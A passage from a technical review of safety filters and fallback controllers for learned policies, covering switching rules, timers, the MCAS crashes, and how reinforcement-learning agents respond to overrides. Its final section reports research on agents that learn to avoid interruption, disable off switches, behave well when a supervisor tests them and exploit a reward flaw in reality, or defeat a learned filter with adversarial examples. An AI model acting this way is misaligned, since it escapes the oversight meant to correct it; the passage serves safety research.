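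The experiments used a detailed simulator of a microgrid, a small local power network. The controllers had to keep a solar inverter's voltage within 3% of its target, and the team searched for starting states that would lead the neural controller into a violation. In the simplest configuration, they found 8 such states among 100,000. The monitor prevented the violation in every case and later returned control to the neural controller. The fallback held control for an average of 7 steps (about 22 milliseconds) with m = 2, 11 steps (about 35 milliseconds) with m = 3 and 16 steps (about 51 milliseconds) with m = 4. These figures measure how long an override lasts at each setting, but not whether the setting prevents another one.

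### Maximising the capable policy's time

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) sets a hard requirement and a soft one. The system must always meet its specification, whatever the capable policy proposes, and it should keep the capable policy active as much of the time as possible.

Their design has no band. The fallback acts only in control cycles when the proposed action could take the system out of the recoverable region. To reduce overrides, the monitor also tries to enlarge this region during operation. When the capable policy proposes an action that leads outside the region, a program tries to prove that the fallback could still recover from there. If the proof succeeds, those states join the region. Another program can search for a short sequence of actions that repairs the fallback where it would fail.

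The guarantee covers deadlines as well as forbidden states. In a test with two connected water tanks, neither level may exceed 0.8 m. If the level in the second tank falls below 0.12 m, it must reach 0.3 m within 30 time units.

One capable policy kept the inflow high all the time, and the test ended in what Maderbacher and colleagues call "rapid switching" with the tanks nearly full. The policy's goal lay beyond the boundary, and nothing in the rule for returning control slowed the switching that resulted.

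Another policy never added water. The return rule was the same, but this time the policy and the fallback settled into a slow cycle. The fallback waited until the last moment at which it could still meet the deadline. After that, nearly every cycle without inflow would have missed the deadline, so the fallback had to keep control until the level reached 0.3 m. The deadline thus acted as a latch, and the specification itself contained a band from 0.12 to 0.3 m.

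A designer who aims only to maximise the capable policy's time in control has no reason to prevent chattering, but preventing it need not reduce that time. When a policy pushes steadily toward the boundary, as in the one-dimensional drone example, it is in control for the same share of the time with or without a hysteresis band. A band reduces that share mainly when overrides are rare.

Overrides were rare in a second test, in which a simulated racing car drove 7.5 laps. The monitor switched to the fallback 123 times in 15,000 control cycles when each new proof covered a small set of states, and 268 times when each proof covered a larger set. The larger sets required fewer successful proofs (803 instead of 2,945), but more of the attempts failed. A hysteresis band would have made each override longer.

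### Planning the return

Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Simplex*, treat the return as a decision problem. Their monitor compares the likely consequences of returning control now with those of keeping the fallback in charge. It simulates many possible futures, with models of the weather, traffic and sensor faults, and scores each step as

speed score − collision risk − 0.5 × switching cost.

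The switching cost is zero for the first switch and grows with the number of switches so far. It applies only to returns, so it never discourages a takeover. The monitor also does not return control at intersections, in roundabouts or during lane changes.

A slow search is acceptable here because the fallback drives the car in the meantime. The search took 0.94 seconds on average with 500 simulated futures per decision, and 3 seconds with 2,000. With the larger number, the average number of switches fell from 5.4 to 3.3, but the average trip time rose from 197 to 231 seconds.

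The method does not guarantee safety or a minimum time between switches. Given enough computing time, the search finds the best decision according to its models, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the approach cannot be verified.

They tested it in a driving simulator, with a neural network as the capable policy and the simulator's autopilot as the fallback. For comparison, a greedy rule returned control whenever the network had the better score for the next step alone. The table gives the average number of returns per run, with the greedy rule first and the planner second. Each controller drove each track 30 times:

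| Track | Camera without faults | Camera permanently blocked | Camera intermittently blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 / 2.4 | 4.6 / 3.8 | 4.1 / 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 / 0.7 | 1.4 / 2.2 | 1.5 / 1.8 |
| 3 | 4.7 / 3.0 | 5.5 / 4.2 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 / 1.5 | 2.9 / 3.2 | 2.2 / 3.3 |

On every track, the planner switched back less often than the greedy rule when there were no faults, and more often when the camera was intermittently blocked. The extra switching may have been worthwhile, since the greedy rule failed to finish far more runs with the blocked camera. But even with a switching penalty, the planner will switch often if its models predict a large enough benefit, whereas a hysteresis band limits the switching rate whatever the models predict.

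### Auto GCAS: hold until the path is clear

Two aviation systems show how release conditions work when the capable controller is a human pilot. Auto GCAS, which rescued the unconscious F-16 student, starts a recovery when the predicted recovery path would come too close to the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues list a requirement that it end the manoeuvre as soon as it determines that the aircraft will clear the terrain.

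This early release is unlikely to cause chattering, because the aircraft is heading away from the ground when the pilot regains control after the 5 g pull-up, and another override would require another dive. An F-16 pilot's goals also rarely conflict with avoiding the ground, so the conflict that drives the slow loop is usually absent.

The requirements, in strict order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. The system must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, so a false alarm doesn't have to leave the pilot and the system competing for control.

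### MCAS: a reset that repeated the override

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX had a release condition that produced this kind of struggle. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board (Euronews, 2019). A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019.

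The US regulator, the FAA (2020), describes in its return-to-service summary how the override repeated. A single faulty sensor could continuously report a high angle of attack. MCAS then pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered with the electric trim switch on the control column. When they released the switch, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. A trim command of any length reset MCAS, so the pilots' own correction allowed it to activate again.

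The overrides could also add up. Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. If a command adds c degrees of nose-down trim and the pilots' correction removes only p degrees, the stabiliser is off by N(c − p) degrees after N cycles. The FAA found that repeated commands could leave the stabiliser so far out of position that the crew could not compensate with the elevator, the movable surface that pilots control with the column. Unlike an ordinary slow loop, which stays within its band, this one could drift until the pilots lost control.

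Fortune (2018) reported that flight data showed more than 30 movements of the Lion Air jet's trim system. That number counts trim movements, not MCAS activations. In its final report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, wrote that the assumptions about how pilots would respond, "coupled with the repetitive MCAS activations, turned out to be incorrect" (quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

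Boeing changed the reset condition for MCAS. The new software allows one activation per sensed high-angle event, and MCAS can activate again only after the aircraft returns to a low angle of attack. The pilots' trim switch no longer rearms it. If a fault keeps the reading high, MCAS activates only once.

This latch would not be enough by itself, because a faulty reading that alternated between high and low would rearm MCAS each time it dropped. The new software therefore also compares two sensors to prevent activation on a false reading, and it limits how far it moves the stabiliser so that the pilots keep enough elevator movement to control the aircraft.

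## Minimum-time rules and what they cost

The simplest release condition for a latch is a timer. The drone's monitor could start a two-second timer at each takeover and return control to the network when it runs out, provided the state is safe by then. This works even if the fallback only brakes and hovers, in which case the safety margin may never rise enough to satisfy a hysteresis rule.

### A timer can hold only the fallback

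The usual dwell-time rule applies to both controllers, which can be dangerous. Suppose the network regains control while the drone is at rest 3 metres from the wall, and the rule prevents another switch for one second. The network accelerates the drone toward the wall at 4 m/s². After 0.87 seconds the drone needs all its remaining distance to stop, but the rule still blocks the override. When the second ends, the drone is 1 metre from the wall, moving at 4 m/s, and needs 2 metres to stop. It hits the wall at 2.8 m/s even under full braking.

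A safe timer therefore has to be one-sided. For their delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues select

the capable policy if the predicted next state is recoverable and t ≥ t₀ + D, and the fallback otherwise,

where t₀ is the time of the last takeover and D is the length of the timer. The timer can prolong the fallback's turn, but it can never delay a takeover.

This rule still limits the average switching rate. Takeovers are at least D apart, and so are returns, so an interval of length L contains at most 2 + 2L/D switches. This gives an average dwell time of D/2 with a chatter bound of 2. The fallback must therefore stay in control for twice the required average dwell time, because the capable policy may be in control only very briefly. Kloos and Majumdar's fixed 89-step hold is a timer of this kind.

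Several published guarantees rely on applying a minimum time to both sides of the switch, including those in *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching* (de Priester and Sanfelice, 2025) and the dwell-time results in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* and *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*. All three designs may keep any controller in charge until its minimum time is up, and they require every controller they use to be stabilising. An unverified policy meets neither condition, so the guarantees don't carry over unchanged to a capable policy with a fallback.

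### How noise can trap a system between two targets

De Priester and Sanfelice study switching between policies that are all acceptable. Their first example has a single state z, whose velocity the controller sets directly. One policy steers z toward −1 with velocity −1 − z, and the other steers it toward +1 with velocity 1 − z. Reaching either target counts as success.

For each policy, a neural network estimates the value of following it from the current state, which is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The reward is higher closer to a target. The supervisor picks the policy with the higher estimated value. Between the two targets, that is the policy heading for the nearer one, so the supervisor's choice changes at z = 0.

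Without noise, this works because both policies move the state away from zero. The drone's two controllers instead push it back toward its takeover boundary from both sides.

Problems start when the measurement is off by 0.3 and the error changes sign every 0.05 seconds. Suppose z is −0.02. The supervisor reads +0.28 and picks the policy for +1, which moves the state to about +0.03. The next reading is −0.27, so the supervisor picks the other policy and the state moves back. The average of the two velocities is −z, which points toward the midpoint. The noise therefore makes the midpoint attract the state instead of repelling it, and the system reaches neither target.

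This noise pattern is close to a worst case, and de Priester and Sanfelice compare it to an adversary. Random errors of the same size would eventually have the same sign several times in a row, letting the state escape.

### A timer that looks ahead

Their remedy is a timer whose length the supervisor recalculates at each switch. The supervisor picks the policy q with the highest value, resets the timer to zero, and simulates q on a noise-free model for up to a maximum time. It then looks for the earliest moment at which some other policy would be clearly better:

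(best other value − value of q) / (|value of q| + ε) ≥ μ,

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. That moment becomes the waiting time. If no such moment comes, the supervisor waits for the maximum time. Once the wait is over, it switches only if another policy has the higher value.

For the example on the line, de Priester and Sanfelice set μ to 0.1 and the maximum wait to 0.5 seconds. After the misreading at z = −0.02, the supervisor keeps the +1 policy active for the full half second, and the state reaches about 0.38. An error of 0.3 can no longer make it look negative, so the state continues to +1. In their simulations, the state reached a target from every starting point they tried, despite the noise.

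The supervisor provably never switches infinitely often in finite time, and on any bounded trajectory some positive minimum time separates the switches. The chosen policy has the highest value at the moment of the switch, so the state has to move before another policy can become better by the fraction μ, and that takes time.

A second theorem states that the system converges to the set of targets and tolerates some noise, but it does not specify how much. The theorem assumes that each policy reaches its own target from every starting point, and that the policy's value falls steadily with distance from that target.

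A hand calculation suggests that, with these settings, the tolerable error is less than 0.3 if an opponent can time the errors. Suppose the state is at −0.24 when a timer runs out, and the opponent adds 0.3. The supervisor reads +0.06 and commits to the policy for +1. Half a second later the state is at about +0.24, and an error of −0.3 sends it back. The opponent can keep this up forever by changing the sign of the error only twice a second. The minimum-time rule has turned the fast chattering into a slow loop, much as a hysteresis band does.

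A maximum wait of about 0.66 seconds would break this loop. De Priester and Sanfelice suggest a wait longer than the noise divided by the system's top speed, which is 0.3 seconds here. That is too short because the state may start on the wrong side of zero and may not move at top speed all the way. However, a longer maximum wait increases the simulation's computing time and may keep the system on a poor policy for longer, especially if μ is large.

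Their second test compares the predictive timer with a fixed one. The state moves in a plane with four targets, and ripples in the reward make the boundaries between the policies irregular. The noise is 0.1 in each direction. Simply choosing the policy with the highest value caused chattering from at least one starting point, even without noise. A fixed timer of 0.5 seconds worked from most starting points, but in one case the state kept moving back and forth between two regions. The predictive timer, which can end a wait early, brought the state to a target from every starting point tested.

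### Random selection with a lock

Switching can also be a by-product of learning which controller is best. In *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, Nakamura, Ito and Ishii consider a system with N controllers and a cost function that changes over time. After each step, their algorithm learns the cost function for that step. It infers the disturbance from the observed motion, then simulates every controller under that disturbance to calculate the cost each would have incurred. This requires an accurate model of the system.

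The algorithm picks controller i with a probability proportional to

exp(−η × total cost of controller i so far),

where η sets how fast it reacts. Drawing a new controller at every step would cause a lot of unnecessary switching. The algorithm therefore keeps the current controller unless its probability has fallen, and even then switches only with a probability equal to the relative drop. If a controller's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.45, for example, there is a 10% chance of switching. This gives the same probabilities as independent draws with as little switching as possible.

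A dwell-time filter then applies the tentative choice, except during the τ steps after a switch, when it keeps the current controller.

To see how large τ must be, suppose every controller satisfies

|x_t| ≤ κρᵗ|x₀| + βW,

where W is the largest possible disturbance and, as before, κ limits the initial growth and ρ sets the shrinkage per step. Over one stretch of τ steps, the state's size changes by a factor of at most κρ^τ, apart from the disturbance. Requiring this factor to be below 1 gives the algorithm's dwell-time condition,

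τ > log κ / log(1/ρ).

With κ = 3 and ρ = 0.9, the threshold is 1.099/0.105 ≈ 10.4, so the lock must last at least 11 steps. After 10 steps the factor is still 1.05, and after 11 it is 0.94.

The state then always satisfies

|x_t| ≤ κ|x₀| + (κ/(1 − κρ^τ) + 1)βW.

This bound is very loose when the lock is just above the threshold. The multiplier of βW falls from about 52 with a lock of 11 steps to 5.7 with 20 steps. A designer who needs to keep the state inside a particular region may therefore need a lock much longer than the threshold.

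If the lock can apply only to the fallback, the capable policy may run for a single step, so a full cycle changes the state by a factor of up to κ²ρ^(D+1), where D is now the length of the fallback's lock in steps. For the same κ and ρ, D must be at least 20. This assumes that the capable policy satisfies the same stability bound as the fallback. If it doesn't, the takeover rule has to keep the state bounded.

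The measure of performance is regret, the algorithm's expected total cost minus the total cost of the best single controller in hindsight. After T steps, the bound has the form

log N/η + CηT,

where C depends on the system and the lock but not on T. Choosing η in proportion to √(log N/T) makes both terms grow as √(T log N). The extra cost per step therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so the bound on it is ten times smaller after 10,000 steps than after 100.

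The lock does little harm here because tentative switches make up a smaller share of all steps as the horizon grows, and each one causes fewer than τ steps with the wrong controller. Overrides depend on danger, so they need not become rarer. A policy that keeps steering toward a wall will keep triggering them, and the lockout will take up the same share of the time however long the system runs.

Nakamura, Ito and Ishii tested four stable controllers with κ = 5.2, ρ = 0.78 and a lock of 7 steps. A calculation from their matrices shows that alternating two of these controllers at every step makes the state grow by about 18% every two steps, ignoring disturbances.

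With randomly changing costs, the algorithm performed about as well without the filter as with it. A second test used a sequence of costs constructed to keep reversing which of those two controllers looked better. Without the filter, both the state and the regret became much larger in this test, so the first test alone would not have shown that the filter was needed.

### Timers for a system that nobody has modelled

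The calculation above needs κ and ρ, which engineers may not know. In *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, Chekan, Etesami and Langbort estimate the minimum time from data. Their system passes through a sequence of modes, each with its own unknown linear dynamics. The algorithm finds out which mode comes next only when it enters the current one, and it decides when to switch. One of their motivating examples is a doctor who switches between treatments and must give each one time to work.

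They require the expected squared size of the state to shrink to at most a fraction a between switches, apart from noise. Let d be the fraction of its Lyapunov function that the current mode loses at each step. Let c₁ and c₂ measure how elongated the level curves of the current and next modes' Lyapunov functions are, with 1 for a circle. The minimum time is then

τ = ln(c₁c₂/a) / (−ln(1 − d)), or one step if that is longer.

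With c₁ = 3, c₂ = 2, a = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the system must stay in the mode for 24 steps. The required time depends on both modes, so it may be different for switching back.

Uncertainty makes the wait longer. The algorithm considers a range of models that fit the data and uses a cautious value for d. If it can guarantee only d = 0.05 in the example, the wait doubles to 49 steps. As data accumulate, the estimate improves and the extra wait shrinks. The regret bound, which includes the cost of staying in a mode longer than necessary, grows roughly as M^(1/4)·n^(3/4) for M modes and n switches, plus a term for the number of switches to a mode that may have a higher cost than the current one.

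This algorithm also has a fallback, but uses it for a different purpose: a known stabilising controller runs in each mode until there is enough data to certify a learned one. The algorithm then keeps the learned controller until the next mode change, and no safety rule can interrupt it before then. In the medical example, the equivalent would be requiring a patient to finish a minimum course of a drug despite a severe reaction.

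### Choosing how long to hold the fallback

Jäger and colleagues set their one-sided timer by simulation. They started the fallback from 11,907 states on each of 100 random paths and recorded how long the robot took to settle within 10 cm of the path. The longest time from any state in the recoverable region was 12.45 seconds, and they used this as the timer for every override.

The effect on average speed, in metres per second, depended on the track:

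| Track | Capable policy alone | Fallback alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 0.544 | 0.498 | 0.543 |
| Square | 0.730 | 0.490 | 0.492 |

On the curved track, the policy seldom or never needed an override. On the square track, it had trouble with the sharp corners, and the combined system lost almost all of the policy's speed advantage. The short straights help to explain this. At its top speed of 0.5 m/s, the fallback moves the robot about 6 metres in 12.45 seconds, and the straights are only 7.5 or 10 metres long, so an override at one corner lasts for most of the straight before the next. The policy alone was not acceptable because it strayed up to 1.375 metres from the path, beyond the limit of 1 metre. Jäger and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the long timer and to a cautious estimate of the recoverable region.

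Even a timer based on the worst simulated case may be too short. In those simulations, a robot that started in the recoverable region never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. On the square track, a system with a deliberately undertrained policy strayed 0.936 metres, because the random paths in the simulations had no corners that sharp. The longest settling time comes from the same simulations, so it may also be an underestimate.

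An adaptive timer can avoid treating every override as the worst case. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, base its length on the state at takeover. Their fallback steers toward a nearby safe point, and a squared measure of the distance to that point falls by at least a factor β at each step. If the measure is E at takeover and must fall to δ, the fallback needs

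D ≥ ln(δ/E)/ln β steps.

With β = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, a takeover at E = 0.5 requires 22 steps, while one at E = 0.1 requires 7. The calculation depends on a bound on the error of the fallback's model. If the real robot recovers more slowly than the calculation assumes, the timer runs out too early.

Cao and colleagues used a fixed timer of 10 steps in their experiment on a real four-legged robot. The robot stayed within its safety limits from the first 15-second run, while the same policy without a fallback did not. This comparison shows that the fallback helped, but it doesn't separate the effect of the timer from that of the takeover itself.

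In their 2026 design, Jäger and colleagues dropped the timer because they considered fixed dwell times too conservative. Control returns to the capable policy once the fallback's Lyapunov function has fallen below a set fraction of its certified level. The robot has several fallbacks, and during a recovery it may switch only to one with a shorter worst-case recovery time, which limits the number of switches.

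One argument against dwell times is that a shared Lyapunov function makes them unnecessary inside the certified region. The proof offered for this shows that the function decreases under the fallback on paths of different curvature, but not that it decreases under the learned policy, so it cannot guarantee convergence when control keeps passing between the two. This weakens the case for dropping dwell times altogether, though the takeover rule still protects the robot.

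### The price of a lockout

Suppose the capable policy runs for an average of T seconds before each override, and the timer then holds the fallback for D seconds. The capable policy's share of the time is

T/(T + D).

With a 12.45-second timer, the capable policy is in control 83% of the time if overrides come after a minute of normal running, 45% if they come after 10 seconds, and 14% if they come after 2 seconds.

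A longer timer does not always reduce this share, because T may depend on D. If the drone's fallback retreats for the whole hold, the network takes proportionally longer to get back to the boundary, so its share stays the same, as it does with a wider hysteresis band. But if the fallback retreats 2 metres and then hovers, each second of hovering lowers the network's share without taking the drone any farther from the boundary. At 1 m/s the network is back at the boundary after 2 seconds, so with a timer of 12.45 seconds its share is only 14%.

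False alarms can take a lot of control time away from the policy because the fallback keeps control for as long as it would after a real alarm. Suppose the monitor checks the state ten times a second and wrongly reports danger in 1% of checks. The average time to a false alarm is then 10 seconds. Even if the policy never does anything unsafe, a 12.45-second timer leaves it in control only 45% of the time, compared with 91% for a one-second timer. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the 45% to 89%.

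An opponent who can trigger overrides can do even more damage. If a false reading sets off the monitor at the first check after each return, the network is in control for only 0.1 seconds in every 12.55, or 0.8% of the time. With the timer, this takes one false reading every 12.55 seconds, whereas without it the opponent would have to keep up the deception almost continuously. De Priester and Sanfelice warn that an opponent in a video game might bait an agent into changing tactics too often. A minimum-time rule limits how often this can happen, but it also makes the effect of each successful bait last longer.

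A release condition based on the state wastes less time on false alarms. If the drone was well inside its recoverable region all along, it already meets the condition, and control can return at the next check. A designer can also keep a short timer to limit how often the controllers alternate.

### Comparing the remedies

A monitor can also look further ahead, to correct earlier, as multi-step filters do, or to check that returning to the capable policy will not lead straight to another override. The longer prediction takes more computing time, and Jäger and colleagues note that a prediction that arrives after the control deadline undermines the safety check. They avoid most of this work by computing recoverable regions in advance and combining them during operation. Their monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the robot's control period.

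The four remedies solve different problems, and a designer can combine them. None of them lets a policy reach a target beyond the safety boundary.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer on the fallback | More than one takeover in any period of length D | The fallback can keep the system safe for the whole period | D seconds for every override, including false alarms |
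| Hysteresis | Rapid switching caused by noise or small movements near the boundary | The band is wider than the noise, the margin changes at a limited rate, and the fallback can cross the band | Longer overrides, and possibly a fallback that never gives control back |
| Latch with a separate release condition | Repeated overrides while the original problem persists | The system can reach the release condition, and a fault cannot set it off by mistake | The task stops until release, and an operator may have to step in |
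| Longer prediction | Late, violent corrections and returns that soon lead to another override | Accurate models of the machine and the capable policy | Computing time and, in multi-step filters, more frequent small corrections |

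## How learning algorithms respond to being overridden

In most of the examples so far, the capable policy did not change between overrides. If a policy keeps learning while a filter corrects it, the overrides become part of its training data and can change what it proposes later.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. If the probabilities for s′ depend only on s and a, the setting is a Markov decision process. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards, in which a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, for some γ below 1. Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s, and choose the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning moves its estimate toward

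R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all next actions a′.

Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the maximum. Both can find the best policy in ordinary training, but they react differently when something replaces the agent's actions.

### Interruptions that change the task

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. A robot that counts these interruptions as part of its task has a reason to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the outdoor work.

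They also give a numerical example. In one state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 and move to a second state. There it earns 1 per step, unless the operator interrupts and forces an action that earns nothing. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, moving on gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and staying gives 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, moving on gives no more than 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore stays in the first state, where the operator never interrupts it.

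Orseau and Armstrong call a learning algorithm safely interruptible if its policy approaches the one that would be best without any further interruptions, even while the interruptions continue. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy:

executed policy = θI(s) · π_INT + (1 − θI(s)) · π.

Here π is the agent's policy, π_INT is the behaviour the operator imposes, I(s) is the probability that the agent should be interrupted in state s, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. During training, θ may approach 1 but must stay below it, so that the agent still tries every action often enough to learn its value.

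Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa is not, because it learns the value of its behaviour with the interruptions included. It becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy, without estimating Q, can be fixed in a similar way.

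### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to almost any kind of override. Their modified-action Markov decision process is an ordinary decision process with one extra part, a function P_A(a | π, s) that gives the probability of executing action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. The agent proposes actions according to π, and the executed policy is

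π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s).

P_A can depend on the whole policy, not just the currently proposed action, so it can describe a supervisor who inspects a network's internal activations before letting it act, as well as a safety filter or a damaged motor.

An agent can avoid overrides in two ways. It can steer toward states with less oversight, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also shape its policy so that the override does not trigger, for example by behaving well whenever a supervisor tests it. Langlois and Everitt work out which of these each common learning objective rewards:

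| Objective | Algorithm | How it values the next step | Rewards steering away from oversight | Rewards shaping the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | It compares only the total rewards of whole policies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | By the best available action | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | By an action drawn from the proposed policy | No | No |
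| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | By an action drawn from the executed policy | Yes | No |

Four propositions support the table. A policy meets the reward-maximisation objective exactly when it is the best policy for the process with overrides. For Bellman optimality, the solution is the best policy for the process without overrides, because the Q-learning equation contains the rewards, the transition probabilities and a maximum over actions, but not P_A. The virtual policy value has the same solution. The empirical policy value describes the return from executing an action now and letting the overrides continue afterwards. An agent using it accounts for future overrides but picks its current action as if that action could not be replaced. In some processes, no policy satisfies this objective.

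Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to these solutions, and that Empirical Sarsa does so when a solution exists. All three proofs require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often.

The predictions were tested in a small environment where the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. The reward for completing the task is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 more in either place. Before a real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs.

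They also used two existing tests. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it. In the other, which they simplified by using a smaller grid, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random actions often replace its own. The average rewards in this table follow from the rules of the simulation test:

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
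|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

A policy that completed the task in both the supervisor's test and reality would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by passing the test and then, in reality, exploiting a flaw in the reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can learn of the flaw from their failures.

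The last two columns show the drawback of that indifference. An algorithm that leaves the off switch alone also drinks the whisky, because it ignores both protective and harmful replacements of its actions.

### A perfect filter need not lower the best return

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that, contrary to what many researchers assume, an ideal safety filter does not limit how well a policy can learn to do its task. The result holds provided that the agent trains and operates with the same filter in place.

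Let Ω be the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the system safe forever. It is the recoverable region of the best possible fallback. In each state s of Ω, call an action safe if it cannot take the system out of Ω. A perfect filter φ then meets two conditions:

φ(s, a) is a safe action for every proposal a, and φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The filter may replace an unsafe proposal with any safe action, so the definition covers both outright switching and small corrections.

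The filtered decision process treats this filter as part of the world. If the agent proposes a, its reward and its next state are those of the executed action:

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)), and P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)).

The separation theorem has three parts. First, the system stays safe throughout training, whatever the agent proposes. Second, any algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered process, if conditions such as sufficient exploration still hold. Third, a policy that is optimal in the filtered process, combined with the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never violates safety. If the learned policy falls short of the optimum by ε, the combination falls short of that best safe policy by at most ε.

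The main step of the proof compares the best values available in a state:

max over all proposals of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E V(s′)] = max over safe actions of [r(s, a) + γ·E V(s′)].

The two sides are equal because the filter can output every safe action and no others. The optimal values in the two processes satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution, so they are equal too.

The theorem assumes that every episode starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that the transition probabilities, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. It also assumes that the agent has a perfect filter, which is hard to achieve for a complex robot.

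Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, prove a similar result for two-player contests. If both players use perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies, so neither player can gain by switching to another safe policy. The proof does not cover an opponent willing to break the safety rules.

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A two-wheeled car had to reach a goal among four pillars, or drive quickly around a circle, without touching a wall. They trained the task policy with a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), and two approximate filters that shared a learned fallback. One filter used a neural network's estimate of safety. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and checked that the car could come almost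 to rest.

With the simulating filter, the car had no violations during training in five runs of each task. With the neural estimate it had some, but fewer than with SAC without a filter or with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which enforces safety constraints on average. Both filtered policies matched or exceeded the returns of these two baselines, and on the circle task the simulating filter gave a clearly higher return than every other method.

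The violation counts exclude the fallback's training, which took two million steps beforehand, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the task policies. The comparison with CPO is also uneven, because its networks had 64 neurons per layer and the other methods' networks had 256. The results show that training with a good filter can work well. But Oh and colleagues report returns and violations, not how often the filter intervened, so we can't tell whether the car learned to slow down by itself.

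### Which action gets the credit

Langlois and Everitt find that Q-learning ignores overrides, while Oh and colleagues list it among the algorithms that learn to perform optimally with a filter. Both results are correct because the training record contains a different action in each case.

Suppose the drone is at the edge of its recoverable region and can either accelerate or brake. The network proposes accelerating, the filter brakes instead, and the return from there is 5. Langlois and Everitt's version of Q-learning records the executed action, so it updates the value of braking. In the filtered process, the agent records its proposal, so it updates the value of accelerating. If both estimates start at 10, training leads to these values:

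| Update rule | Value of accelerating | Value of braking | Proposal after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the executed action | 10 | 5 | Accelerate |
| Credit the proposed action | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Credit the executed action and give the rejected proposal zero | 0 | 5 | Brake |

When credit goes to the executed action, the network gets no data on accelerating, because the filter always blocks it. Its estimate for accelerating stays at the starting value, and it may propose the same blocked command forever. If both estimates had started at 0, the network would have learned to brake. The convergence proof does not apply here because it requires the agent to try every action in every state, which a perfect filter prevents. Orseau and Armstrong avoid the problem by letting some interruptions fail at random, but a drone's designer can't allow occasional crashes into the wall.

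If the algorithm credits the outcome to the action the agent proposed, it treats the override as an ordinary consequence of the agent's choice. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky. They add that this works only if the override depends on the state and the proposed action alone. An ordinary Markov decision process cannot represent a supervisor who also examines the rest of the policy.

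But an agent that takes overrides into account can learn to get around them. This requires the filter to have errors the agent can exploit, as a learned filter may. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce adversarial examples that defeated a learned filter.

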